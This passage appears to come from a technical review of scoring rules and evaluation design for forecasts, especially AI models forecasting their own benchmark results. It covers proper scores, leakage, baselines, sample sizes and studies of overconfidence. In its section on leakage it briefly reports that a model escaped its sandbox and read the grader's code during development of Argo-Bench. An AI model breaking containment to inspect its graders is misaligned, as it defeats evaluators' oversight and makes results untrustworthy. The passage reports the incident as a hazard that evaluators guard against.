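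Merrill and colleagues suggest calculating Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail as an alternative to CRPS. But when they tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of measles results, more capable models did better at every one. CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds, so the reversal must come mostly from thresholds above the 90th percentile. To detect it, a set of thresholds would have to extend well beyond most actual results.

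The statistical evidence from Freeciv is moderate. The correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Of the four quantities that often fall, only the treasury gave a significant result by itself at turn 270. The other three together had a correlation of −0.26, which isn't significant. But the pattern grew stronger when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each release family, reaching −0.68 across 16 models. It also appeared among OpenAI's models alone.

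Self-forecasts of percentage scores can't overshoot by this much. Forecasts of running time, costs or the number of attempts needed have no such limit, so a model's average error could depend on one or two wild extrapolations. Telling the model what it is forecasting might help, though not reliably. When the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation with capability rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, although the four models the researchers questioned had recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases.

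### A ranking that survived rescoring

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) found no such reversal in *SocietyBench*. They asked six language models to forecast how five real news stories developed, after changing the names and dates so that the models couldn't rely on memory. One part asks for the probability that an event will happen within a given period. Its score is 100 × (1 − average absolute error), with some questions weighted more than others. This is the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration.

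The researchers rescored the answers to check whether the choice of rule affected the results. They report that the order of the models stayed the same under the Brier and log scores. Their table gives the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, all converted to a 100-point scale.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Doubao | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted absolute error | 75.3 | 64.3 | 11.0 |
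| Brier | 70.8 | 57.4 | 13.4 |
| Log | 65.0 | 45.4 | 19.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to weaker models making more confident errors, which the proper rules penalise more heavily. If a model makes more errors of every size, its rank won't depend on how much more a rule penalises the large ones. But among the Freeciv models, those with better threshold probabilities also had larger overshoots.

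The published figures are weaker evidence about the models with similar scores. Doubao, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are within 1.8 points of each other on the linear score. A linear score of 64.3 means an average absolute error of 0.357. The Brier score could then be anywhere from 0.127, if every error is the same size, to 0.357, if every forecast is either perfect or completely wrong. The four models also make different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 on events that didn't happen and 46 on events that did, compared with 72 and 60 for Doubao. The claim that the full order stayed the same may well be correct, but outsiders can't check it because the release doesn't include the models' individual answers.

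This kind of score also can't detect the problem that Merrill and colleagues found, because probabilities for yes/no events have no counterpart to a quantile that is thousands of times too high. The stable ranking therefore doesn't imply that the same models would keep their order if they had to forecast quantities.

### Misses and false alarms in weather forecasts

Another reversal comes from a field with far more data. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested single-number forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, up to ten days ahead, using the same forecasts and observations throughout. Only the scoring changed:

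- Squared error on the occasions when a record actually fell. HRES generally did best.
- A squared error that counts only what happens beyond the record threshold, but applies to all occasions. HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.
- CRPS beyond the threshold, after a statistical procedure had turned each model's forecasts into well-calibrated distributions. HRES no longer had a consistent lead, and for cold records two of the AI models beat it at medium and long lead times.

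HRES predicted 52% more heat records than occurred. It missed 47% of the real ones, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted only 38% as many records as occurred. It missed 73% of the real ones, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. A likely reason Aurora predicted so few is that developers train AI models to minimise squared or absolute error, which favours forecasts near the centre of the range of possible outcomes.

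Checking forecasts only when a record was broken leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster can do well by always predicting records. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. The second score has the opposite bias, penalizing false alarms more heavily than misses. If the record is 40 degrees, a forecast of 39 is penalized 1 point when the temperature reaches 41, while a forecast of 41 is penalized 3 points when it reaches 39, although both are off by 2 degrees. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's penalty for heat records on this score.

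Biegert and colleagues also separated calibration from discrimination. The four models discriminated about equally well, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how each model turned its information into a number, a step an evaluator can often correct afterwards.

The same problem arises with self-forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Suppose evaluators check a model's predictions only on the tests where it successfully carried out a cyberattack. A model that always predicts success would get a perfect score, so evaluators also need to check the predictions for the tests it failed.

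### The case for ignoring large misses

Some large misses have nothing to do with the forecaster. The file of a model's answers may be corrupt, or a grader may reject correct work because of its formatting. Suppose a model should score 70 on each of 20 benchmarks, but a faulty grader records 0 on two of them. One forecaster predicted 66 on every benchmark, and another predicted 63.

| | Predicted 66 | Predicted 63 |
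|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 450 | 441 |
| Mean absolute error | 10.2 | 12.6 |
| Average exponential payoff, c = 10 | 0.603 | 0.447 |

Two faults are enough to put the worse forecaster ahead on squared error. Absolute error still ranks the two correctly because the faults add almost equally to both forecasters' errors, so this comparison doesn't need a score that flattens out for large misses.

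The argument is stronger when each model forecasts its own results, because a fault may affect only one model. Suppose two models each score 70, the first having predicted 66 and the second 63, and the grader fails on two of the first model's runs but none of the second's. The first model's mean absolute error is 10.2 and the second's is 7, so the first ranks lower even though its forecasts were better. The exponential payoff still ranks the first model higher, at 0.603 against 0.497.

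A score whose penalty levels off for large errors may also suit how the forecasts are used. If an error of 30 points already makes a forecast useless for planning, an error of 60 does no further harm, so the evaluator doesn't need a score that distinguishes between them.

### The case against

An exponential payoff doesn't separate a broken grader from a model that is badly wrong about itself, because in both cases the forecast is far from the recorded result. Evaluators who suspect faults can check for them directly, and large misses are a good place to start. They can then rerun the broken tests or exclude them under a rule set in advance. Once only sound results remain, the main reason for ignoring large misses no longer applies.

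Ignoring rare, large penalties can also favour overconfident forecasters. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) simulated results from a bell curve and compared two forecasts of its 99% quantile. One used the true standard deviation and the other used a standard deviation 15% too small. Most results fall below both quantiles, so the lower, overconfident forecast usually scores better because it is closer. It scores worse only when a rare high result occurs. In sets of four results, the overconfident forecast had the better score 91% of the time, although its average penalty over all the sets was higher. Larger sets reduced the problem, and with 100 results per set the forecast with the true standard deviation scored better in most comparisons.

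Corani and colleagues conclude that evaluators should generally trust the mean score when it conflicts with a median, an average rank or a count of wins. Their argument is about how to combine proper scores, so it doesn't rule out an exponential payoff that the evaluator chose because it matches the real consequences. But it is a reason not to use such a payoff merely to stop a few bad results from dominating the average, since those results may be the only evidence of overconfidence.

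A simple safeguard is to report the worst misses separately. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI systems that forecast future events, reports the average of the worst 10% of log penalties alongside the overall mean, because the mean can hide a catastrophic loss on one question. For the ten benchmarks at the start of this section, the same average for absolute error would be 50 for A and 8 for B. Reporting these next to the payoffs of 0.656 and 0.449 would show that A is usually closer but occasionally very wrong.

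The average also doesn't show where the misses occurred. Suppose eight of the benchmarks test ordinary programming and the other two test hacking. If A predicted 10 on both hacking benchmarks and scored 60, it seriously underestimated a dangerous capability, but its average payoff is still 0.656, the same as if it had predicted 60 and scored 10.

These two errors usually have different consequences. An underestimate might lead a company to release a model without adequate safeguards, while an overestimate might lead to unnecessary testing or a delayed release. Overestimates can also do harm, since people may stop heeding warnings after enough false alarms, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be equally harmful.

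Using a different tolerance for each direction is only a partial solution. With a tolerance of 5 points for underestimates and 20 for overestimates, a miss of 8 points scores 0.20 if the forecast was too low and 0.67 if it was too high. A miss of 50 points scores 0.00005 or 0.08. The difference is greatest for misses of about 9 points and then shrinks, so direction matters little for the most serious errors. Pinball loss doesn't have this problem, because the ratio between its two penalties is the same for errors of any size.

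For stated probabilities, the choice between the Brier and log scores also affects how heavily underestimates are penalised. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that for rare events the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability, while the log score takes account of the relative difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task. Stating 0.1% or 1.9% adds the same 0.00008 to the expected Brier penalty. Under the log score, the underestimate adds 0.014 and the overestimate adds 0.003. The log score penalises the underestimate more because the event is rare. If the true chance were 99%, it would instead penalise the overestimate more, so a forecast of 99.9% would score worse than one of 98.1%.

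## Setting up a fair comparison of forecasters

A fair comparison depends mostly on decisions the evaluator makes before seeing any results. In order, the evaluator should:

1. Fix the question, the outcome and the number of runs.
2. Record the forecasts before the results exist, or at least before anyone publishes them.
3. Choose the scoring rule and any tolerance, reference forecast or floor.
4. Choose the baselines that a useful forecaster should beat.
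5. Decide how missing forecasts will count.
6. Score every forecaster on the same questions.
7. Report how uncertain the comparison is.

### The question and the outcome

"What will you score on this benchmark?" is too vague to grade. On *Argo-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 32.6 points at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 59.5 at its highest, so a forecaster that assumed the wrong setting could miss by about 27 points. The wording of a task can matter even more. In one group of tasks, agents had to decide where to cut courier bonuses. Their mean score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned an experiment that had withheld some of them. The forecaster therefore needs the exact prompt the agent will receive, the effort setting, the tools, and the limits on time and turns.

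The evaluator also has to specify whether the outcome is one run or an average over several, and how to treat a run that stops early. *Argo-Bench* grades whatever the agent had submitted by then. Dropping unfinished runs would change the forecast to the probability of success given that the run finishes, which is usually higher than the probability of success across all runs.

Grading errors change the best forecast too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a constant share of recorded outcomes is wrong, a forecaster can get a better log score by stating less extreme probabilities than it believes. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure of completing a task, but the grader gets 2% of results wrong. The chance that the grader records a success is then 97.9%. If the evaluator defines the outcome as the recorded grade and discloses the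 error rate, 97.9% is the model's honest forecast.

### Leakage

Researchers often test forecasters on past events because waiting for new ones takes months. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak into such tests.

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that the evaluator already has one. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that gets this question in 2025, and knows that the evaluator has an answer, can work out that it is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason.

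Search tools can leak answers even when the evaluator restricts them to older pages. Some pages have the wrong date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what people consider important now. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Developers' stated cutoff dates for training data are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about meetings between Biden and Xi that year, and it returned none. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it returned the date of the two leaders' November meeting, though this may have been a guess based on earlier reports. The researchers recommend treating the model's release date as the safe limit.

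Self-forecasts probably have a similar problem, because a model may have had access to published scores for itself or a related model. Its original training data can't include results from after its release, but its developer may update it later, and a search tool can find current leaderboards. The training data may also include scores for its predecessor or for a smaller model in the same family. Using such scores is fine if the evaluator only wants an accurate number, but misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can estimate its own abilities from a description of the task.

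The safest test uses a new benchmark with no published results, and the model forecasts without access to search. On an older benchmark, the evaluator can remove the benchmark's name, as Park and colleagues did, and check whether the forecasts are more accurate than simply repeating a related model's score. The choice of tasks can also leak information. If an evaluator drops every task that took over a day and then asks how long the rest will take, a model told about the cutoff can infer that every answer is at most 24 hours.

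An agent with tools might also look for the answers. While the researchers were developing *Argo-Bench*, one model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read the grader's code. They used stricter isolation for the final runs. An evaluator should also store timestamped forecasts where the agent can't edit them.

### Scales and floors

*Argo-Bench* shows why an evaluator should settle the scale in advance. It calculates a weighted interval score on the transformed scale described earlier and converts it to

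grade = 100 × (1 − WIS/0.623).

The scale for each quantity depends on a reference forecast, which usually assumes no change from the latest visible value. The constant 0.623 is the reference forecasts' median penalty, so a forecast that does as well as a typical reference scores 0.

The choice of reference can make the same forecasts look excellent or poor. For courier pay in June, the models' forecasts had a median error of 1.57% and an average grade of 84.7. When the researchers regraded them against a reference with a standard deviation of $1.0 million instead of $13.2 million, the average fell to 6.0. The tolerance in an exponential payoff has a similar effect. The researchers disclose that they set seven references after seeing the outcomes. Leaving out the affected tasks changed each model's overall score by at most 3.8 points, but it moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra after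 the two had been almost level.

*Argo-Bench* applies two floors to forecasting scores. The first, −200, applies to each forecast a task requires, after averaging if the forecast covers several series. The second raises a model's average over all its forecasting tasks to 0 if it is negative, so that a few very bad forecasts can't outweigh the rest of the benchmark. This second floor affects eight of the fourteen models, and it would give a model averaging −5 the same credit as one averaging −150. The published forecasting column still shows these eight with 0.4 to 6.1 points, presumably because it includes other graded work, but *Argo-Bench* acknowledges that the column separates only the strongest models.

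To see whether the −200 floor encouraged dishonest forecasts, the researchers treated each submitted forecast as the model's real belief and searched for a different one with a better expected grade. Honesty was best for 96.7% of the series, and dishonesty could gain only 0.12 points on average. They also tested a common alternative that divides each penalty by the reference's penalty on the same series and sets negative scores to zero. Under that score, honesty was best for just 18.6% of the series, and a narrower interval would have improved the expected score in 71.9%. A floor does little harm if forecasters rarely expect to reach it, but a floor at zero on every question lets a weak forecaster gamble without losing points.

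Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a method that limits the forecasts instead of the scores. Metaculus uses the log score and adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every continuous forecast, on a scale where a completely flat forecast has a density of 1. No result within the question's range can then have a density below 0.01, so the log penalty can't exceed 4.6. A forecaster could gain slightly by submitting a sharper distribution to offset the added density, but has no reason to gamble. Metaculus also limits densities to about 35, which prevents the unlimited rewards for narrow spikes described earlier. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, a forecaster couldn't put all its probability in a range narrower than about 3 points.

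### Baselines and missing forecasts

For probabilities of success, the obvious baselines are 50% on every task and the model's success rate on similar earlier tasks. For benchmark scores, one baseline is the previous model's score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 36.8 on *Argo-Bench* and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.5. Using the older model's score as the forecast for the newer one would have missed by about 13 points, so a self-forecast with a larger error would have added nothing.

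Any number in the prompt should also serve as a baseline. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests language models' forecasts of world events, with some questions taken from prediction markets. Some prompts include the market's current price, which amounts to a forecast by the crowd. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. An evaluator who tells a model its predecessor's score should likewise report how well the model would have done by repeating that score.

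Models sometimes refuse to forecast or give an answer that the software can't read. Leaving these cases out lets a model improve its average by skipping the tasks it finds hardest to predict, but filling the gaps can cause problems too. *ForecastBench* filled them with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on the others. Most models do worse than the market, so a weak model could have gained by leaving market questions blank, though the strongest models answered everything. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gave equal probability to every possible answer when a competing system submitted nothing. *Argo-Bench* records −200, its worst possible score, for a missing series.

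Filling in missing self-forecasts with 50% isn't always neutral, since 50% is a bad forecast for a model that completes 95% of its tasks. Using the baseline forecast instead is fairer, provided the evaluator also reports how many forecasts were missing.

In its tournaments for forecasting bots, Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their scores, and a skipped question scores zero. In spring 2026, one bot answered 51 of 297 questions and ranked 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Ranking by the sum rewards bots for answering more questions and makes a high rank less likely to be luck.

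### Adjusting for different questions

Scores on different questions are hard to compare because some outcomes are easier to predict. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a person's mean Brier score depends on which events that person chose to forecast. The simplest solution is to give everyone the same questions, but that isn't possible if new models keep arriving and old questions have already resolved.

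The ForecastBench leaderboard therefore adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for each question:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − question difficulty + average difficulty.

Suppose one forecaster averages 0.20 on questions with a difficulty of 0.25, and another averages 0.10 on questions with a difficulty of 0.08. If the average difficulty is 0.15, their adjusted scores are 0.10 and 0.17, so the first forecaster did better.

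The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price. For other questions, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. This works best if many forecasters answer overlapping questions. The benchmark's superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, took part once, in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions. The two can therefore be compared only through the scores of other AI models. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that this is extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

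The adjustment also assumes that a harder question raises everyone's penalty equally. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher on a question, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. The adjustment therefore makes an average forecaster look better on questions where the market's score was worse. Even so, Dominus cites simulations by the benchmark's creators in which the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

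Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average adjusted Brier score. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers pointed out the mistake. For a single unadjusted forecast, the index reduces to the linear rule, which is improper. With ten independent questions, the forecast that maximizes the expected index is already very close to the honest one. Because the index takes the square root after averaging, it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Taking the root for each question before averaging could change that order.

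The index isn't comparable across dates, because the average difficulty changes as questions resolve. Dominus notes that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts dated from 2024.

Metaculus compares forecasters on shared questions using Peer scores. A Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their Peer scores are 49, 6 and −55, which sum to zero. Metaculus's FutureEval project combines these comparisons into a skill score, with GPT-4o set at 0. All the models on the project's leaderboard get the same simple prompt and forecast events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes in its first year of forecasting, because a model's performance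 tends to decline as its training data ages.

Self-forecasts need one more step because each model forecasts its own results, even on the same task, and the results of a model that nearly always succeeds may be far easier to predict. An evaluator can solve this by asking every model to forecast every model's results, so that all the forecasters are scored on the same outcomes. If a model's advantage over the others is larger on its own results than on theirs, that is evidence that it has information specific to itself.

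### How many questions are enough

Bounded payoffs make it possible to guarantee a given precision. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, covers the average of n independent payoffs between 0 and 1. The probability that this average is at least t away from the true mean is no more than

2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting t to 0.05 and the probability to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 738. With that many independent questions, the average is within 0.05 of the true mean with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of payoffs. A margin of 0.1 requires 185 questions, and a margin of 0.02 requires 4,612.

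Unbounded scores have no such guarantee. Suppose a model's forecasts of running time are off by a million hours on one task in 10,000 and by one hour on the rest. Its true mean error is about 101 hours, but a sample of 738 tasks has a 93% chance of including none of the million-hour errors, in which case the average error in the sample will be one hour.

The number of questions also grows with the square of the range of scores. If forecasts must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%, a log penalty can vary by about 6.9, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 35,200 questions. These figures cover the worst case. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 62 questions should be enough for a margin of 0.05 under the usual normal approximation.

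### Paired differences and related tasks

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's overall score on *Argo-Bench* is 52.0 to 67.1, and the interval for GPT-6 Astra is 43.8 to 59.8. These intervals overlap, but subtracting the scores task by task gives Claude Opus 5.5 a lead of 7.7 points, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.7. A hard task tends to lower both models' scores, and the subtraction removes this shared variation.

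The same method works for forecasts. If two forecasters' scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With a correlation of 0.8, pairing gives as much precision as five times as many questions without it. (The Hoeffding guarantee is more demanding for differences, because they range from −1 to 1. A margin of 0.05 takes 2,952 questions.)

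Averaging the score differences is more informative than counting wins. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 identical questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, with an interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are compatible with a small lead for either side.

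All these calculations require independent questions, and tasks from one benchmark aren't independent. They often share a format, a grader and a set of tools, so one mistaken belief about the tools can spoil every forecast. If n questions come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. For ten benchmarks of 74 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the 740 tasks are equivalent to only about 89 independent ones.

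The 210 tasks in *Argo-Bench* include many variants of the same scenario. *Argo-Bench* calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 146 groups of related tasks instead of from the individual tasks. Each model ran only once per task at a given setting, so the intervals don't reflect variation between runs. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in a tournament.

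Gambling can also help a forecaster rank first when tasks succeed or fail together. Suppose 100 tasks all need the same web browser, which has a 50% chance of working, and a model will complete all of them if the browser works and none if it doesn't. An honest forecaster states 50% for each task and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler states 100% for each task and scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected penalty is twice as high, but it beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues raise this problem for forecasts that all depend on one election, and recommend testing forecasters over several periods. For self-forecasts, the equivalent is to use several benchmarks with different tools and graders.

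Comparing many models creates more chances for a lucky result. If 20 forecasters are all exactly as good as the baseline, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag one of them on average. In the analysis by Dominus, two of the 527 sets of forecasts seemed to beat the market price, but neither result remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### What to report

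No single number shows how accurate the forecasts were, how bad the worst ones were and which way they erred. Paleka and colleagues recommend at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. *Argo-Bench* reports absolute error and interval coverage beside its grade, and the coverage reveals that the models' 80% intervals contained the result only 44.8% of the time. A basic report on self-forecasts could use this template:

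| | Probabilities of success | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score | Mean Brier score | Mean weighted interval score, or CRPS for full distributions |
| Large misses | Mean log penalty for the worst 10% of forecasts | Mean absolute error for the worst 10% of forecasts |
| Direction of error | Mean forecast minus success rate | Mean forecast minus mean result, and the share of results above and below the stated intervals |

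The evaluator should report the proper score, the paired difference from the baseline with its 95% interval, the number of questions and groups, and the number of missing forecasts.

If a forecaster gives only single numbers, the evaluator uses mean absolute error instead of the interval score. The evaluator should also fill in the template separately for tests of dangerous capabilities, so that good forecasts on other tests can't hide an underestimate of those capabilities.

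## What studies of AI self-forecasts have found

Researchers have asked language models to forecast their own results before starting a task, while working on it and after finishing. On coding and engineering tasks, the forecasts were too optimistic at all three stages. The studies mostly report averages and correlations instead of proper scores, and these measures leave out some information about how good the forecasts were.

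### Forecasts before the work

In the forecasts on Python tasks described earlier, Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. In the prompt, they told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very costly mistake.

In one study of 1,140 tasks, every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Llama and GPT models showed no clear improvement over weaker ones in the same family. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, and discrimination seemed to improve. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025, so the exact pattern may not hold for current models.

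Average overconfidence and AUROC measure different things, but even together they can miss serious errors. In the earlier example of ten tasks, the constant 60% forecasts and the 90%/30% forecasts score the same on both, although the second set has a much worse Brier score. Each model's Brier score, split into its components, would have revealed such errors.

### Forecasts and paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models could use their forecasts to make money. Each model received nine of the one-dollar contracts described earlier, one after another, and learned the results only of those it accepted. Half the contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved, and half from 193 that every model had failed. On average, a model that accepted every contract or none would therefore earn zero, and a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

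All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, with average forecasts above 50%, but some became profitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most.

A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because its average profit depends on where it sets its threshold for accepting contracts. The average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks it accepts and the share of unsolvable ones. Suppose a model's forecasts have an AUROC of about 0.71. If it accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 4 cents per contract. With a stricter threshold,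 it might accept 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents.

These profits are limited evidence of self-knowledge, because every model had solved the same tasks and failed all the others. A model only needed to recognise which tasks are hard for language models in general, and knowing its own particular strengths would not have increased its profit.

### How rational the decisions were

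Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated forecasts. They grouped the decisions by the model's accumulated profit and looked in each group for a threshold that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. The best threshold correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

They also calculated a utility function u for each model, which represents how much the model values each level of profit. If p is the threshold when the model has w dollars, then at that threshold accepting and declining are equally good:

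p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

The utility functions all rose with profit, which the researchers count as further evidence of rationality, but a utility function calculated this way has to rise with profit. Rearranging the equation shows that, with a threshold of p, the next dollar is always worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. This ratio is two thirds for a threshold of 60%, and it is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%.

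The consistent thresholds are better evidence, but the models stated their probability and then their decision on one line, which makes it easy for the decision to follow the number. Also, if a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold below all its forecasts correctly predicts 95% of its decisions.

The models were also risk-averse, so their thresholds for accepting a contract were generally above 50%. This caution can compensate for overconfidence. A model that overstates every chance of success by 10 percentage points but only accepts contracts it rates above 60% makes the same choices as an accurate model with a threshold of 50%. Profit therefore depends on a model's attitude to risk as well as the quality of its forecasts.

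### Forecasts during the work

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix reported problems in real software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call, so even its first estimate wasn't strictly an advance forecast.

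All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through each task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than after the first call for only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

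The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in the tasks and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two groups of forecasts widened at first, then narrowed as confidence in the failing attempts caught up. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better again when a final prompt asked them to reflect on their submitted work. An evaluator comparing two agents' forecasts should therefore collect both at the same stage of the work.

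### Forecasts after the work

In Cole and colleagues' OWE-Bench study, fourteen models attempted each task eight times. After each run, the model forecast that run's score on both the test cases provided during the work and the hidden ones. The comparison covers 21 of the 26 tasks.

All fourteen models forecast too high, by an average of 21 points. The average overestimate ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models' 80% intervals contained the hidden score in 55% of runs. The score was below the interval in 44% of runs and above it in only about 1%, compared with the 10% above it that a calibrated forecaster would have had. The intervals were therefore too high, and widening them at both ends would have corrected this inefficiently.

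The models seem to have erred mainly by overestimating how well their work would transfer to new cases. The finished work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. On the 14 tasks where they forecast the provided-case scores accurately, they expected a drop of 7 points, but the actual drop was 20.

In one task, the agent had to write programs that rebuild machined parts from drawings. Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt perfectly reproduced both example parts that Cole and colleagues show, then scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. In half of all runs, the agent named a risk that its work would not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as for the others.

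These forecasts were made at the end of a run, so they don't show how accurate the same models would be before starting. Forecasting should be easier at the end, because the forecaster no longer has to guess whether the agent will find a workable approach or run out of time. But a forecaster who sees a log full of successful tests may also be more optimistic than one who sees only the task description.

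Beam 1.0 had the smallest overestimate, but forecasting zero for every run would have been more accurate. The model averaged 3.3% across all 26 tasks. Even if it earned all its points on the 21 tasks in the forecasting study, its average there would be about 4%. Forecasting zero would therefore have missed by about 4 points at most, while the model's own forecasts missed by at least 13.

The forecasts were more useful for choosing between attempts. Submitting the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight gave 41% of the improvement in hidden score that perfect hindsight would give. Choosing by score on the provided cases, which the evaluator already has, gave 50%.

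### The average error and the average payoff

Like the other average errors discussed earlier, the 21-point figure doesn't determine the average exponential payoff.

Two of the OWE-Bench tasks asked for methods that would work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions. The forecasts for these two were about 50 points too high, so the average overestimate on the other 19 was about 18 points. If every forecast had missed by its group's average, the average payoff at a tolerance of 10 points would have been 0.15. With the same average overestimate, the average payoff would have been about 0.6 if the forecasts on those 19 tasks were exactly right two thirds of the time and 54 points too high the rest of the time.

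The published figure is also an average of signed errors, so forecasts that were too low offset some that were too high. The mean absolute error is therefore at least 21 points.

### Whether a forecast is about the model itself

A model could forecast its own results fairly well just by knowing how AI systems usually perform. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this with nine evaluations and twelve model set-ups from six companies. Most evaluations measured behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and one measured capability.

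The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, such as academic subjects, and measured each model's rate in every condition. They then asked the model to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. The table compares these self-predictions with predictions made from the same information without self-knowledge.

| Information given | Model predicts its own behaviour | Comparison |
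|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 from an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

More information improved predictions, but asking models about themselves did not. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside model, predicted the other models' behaviour from their records better than they predicted it themselves, by 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). The difference in the last row could be due to chance. When models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own answers did.

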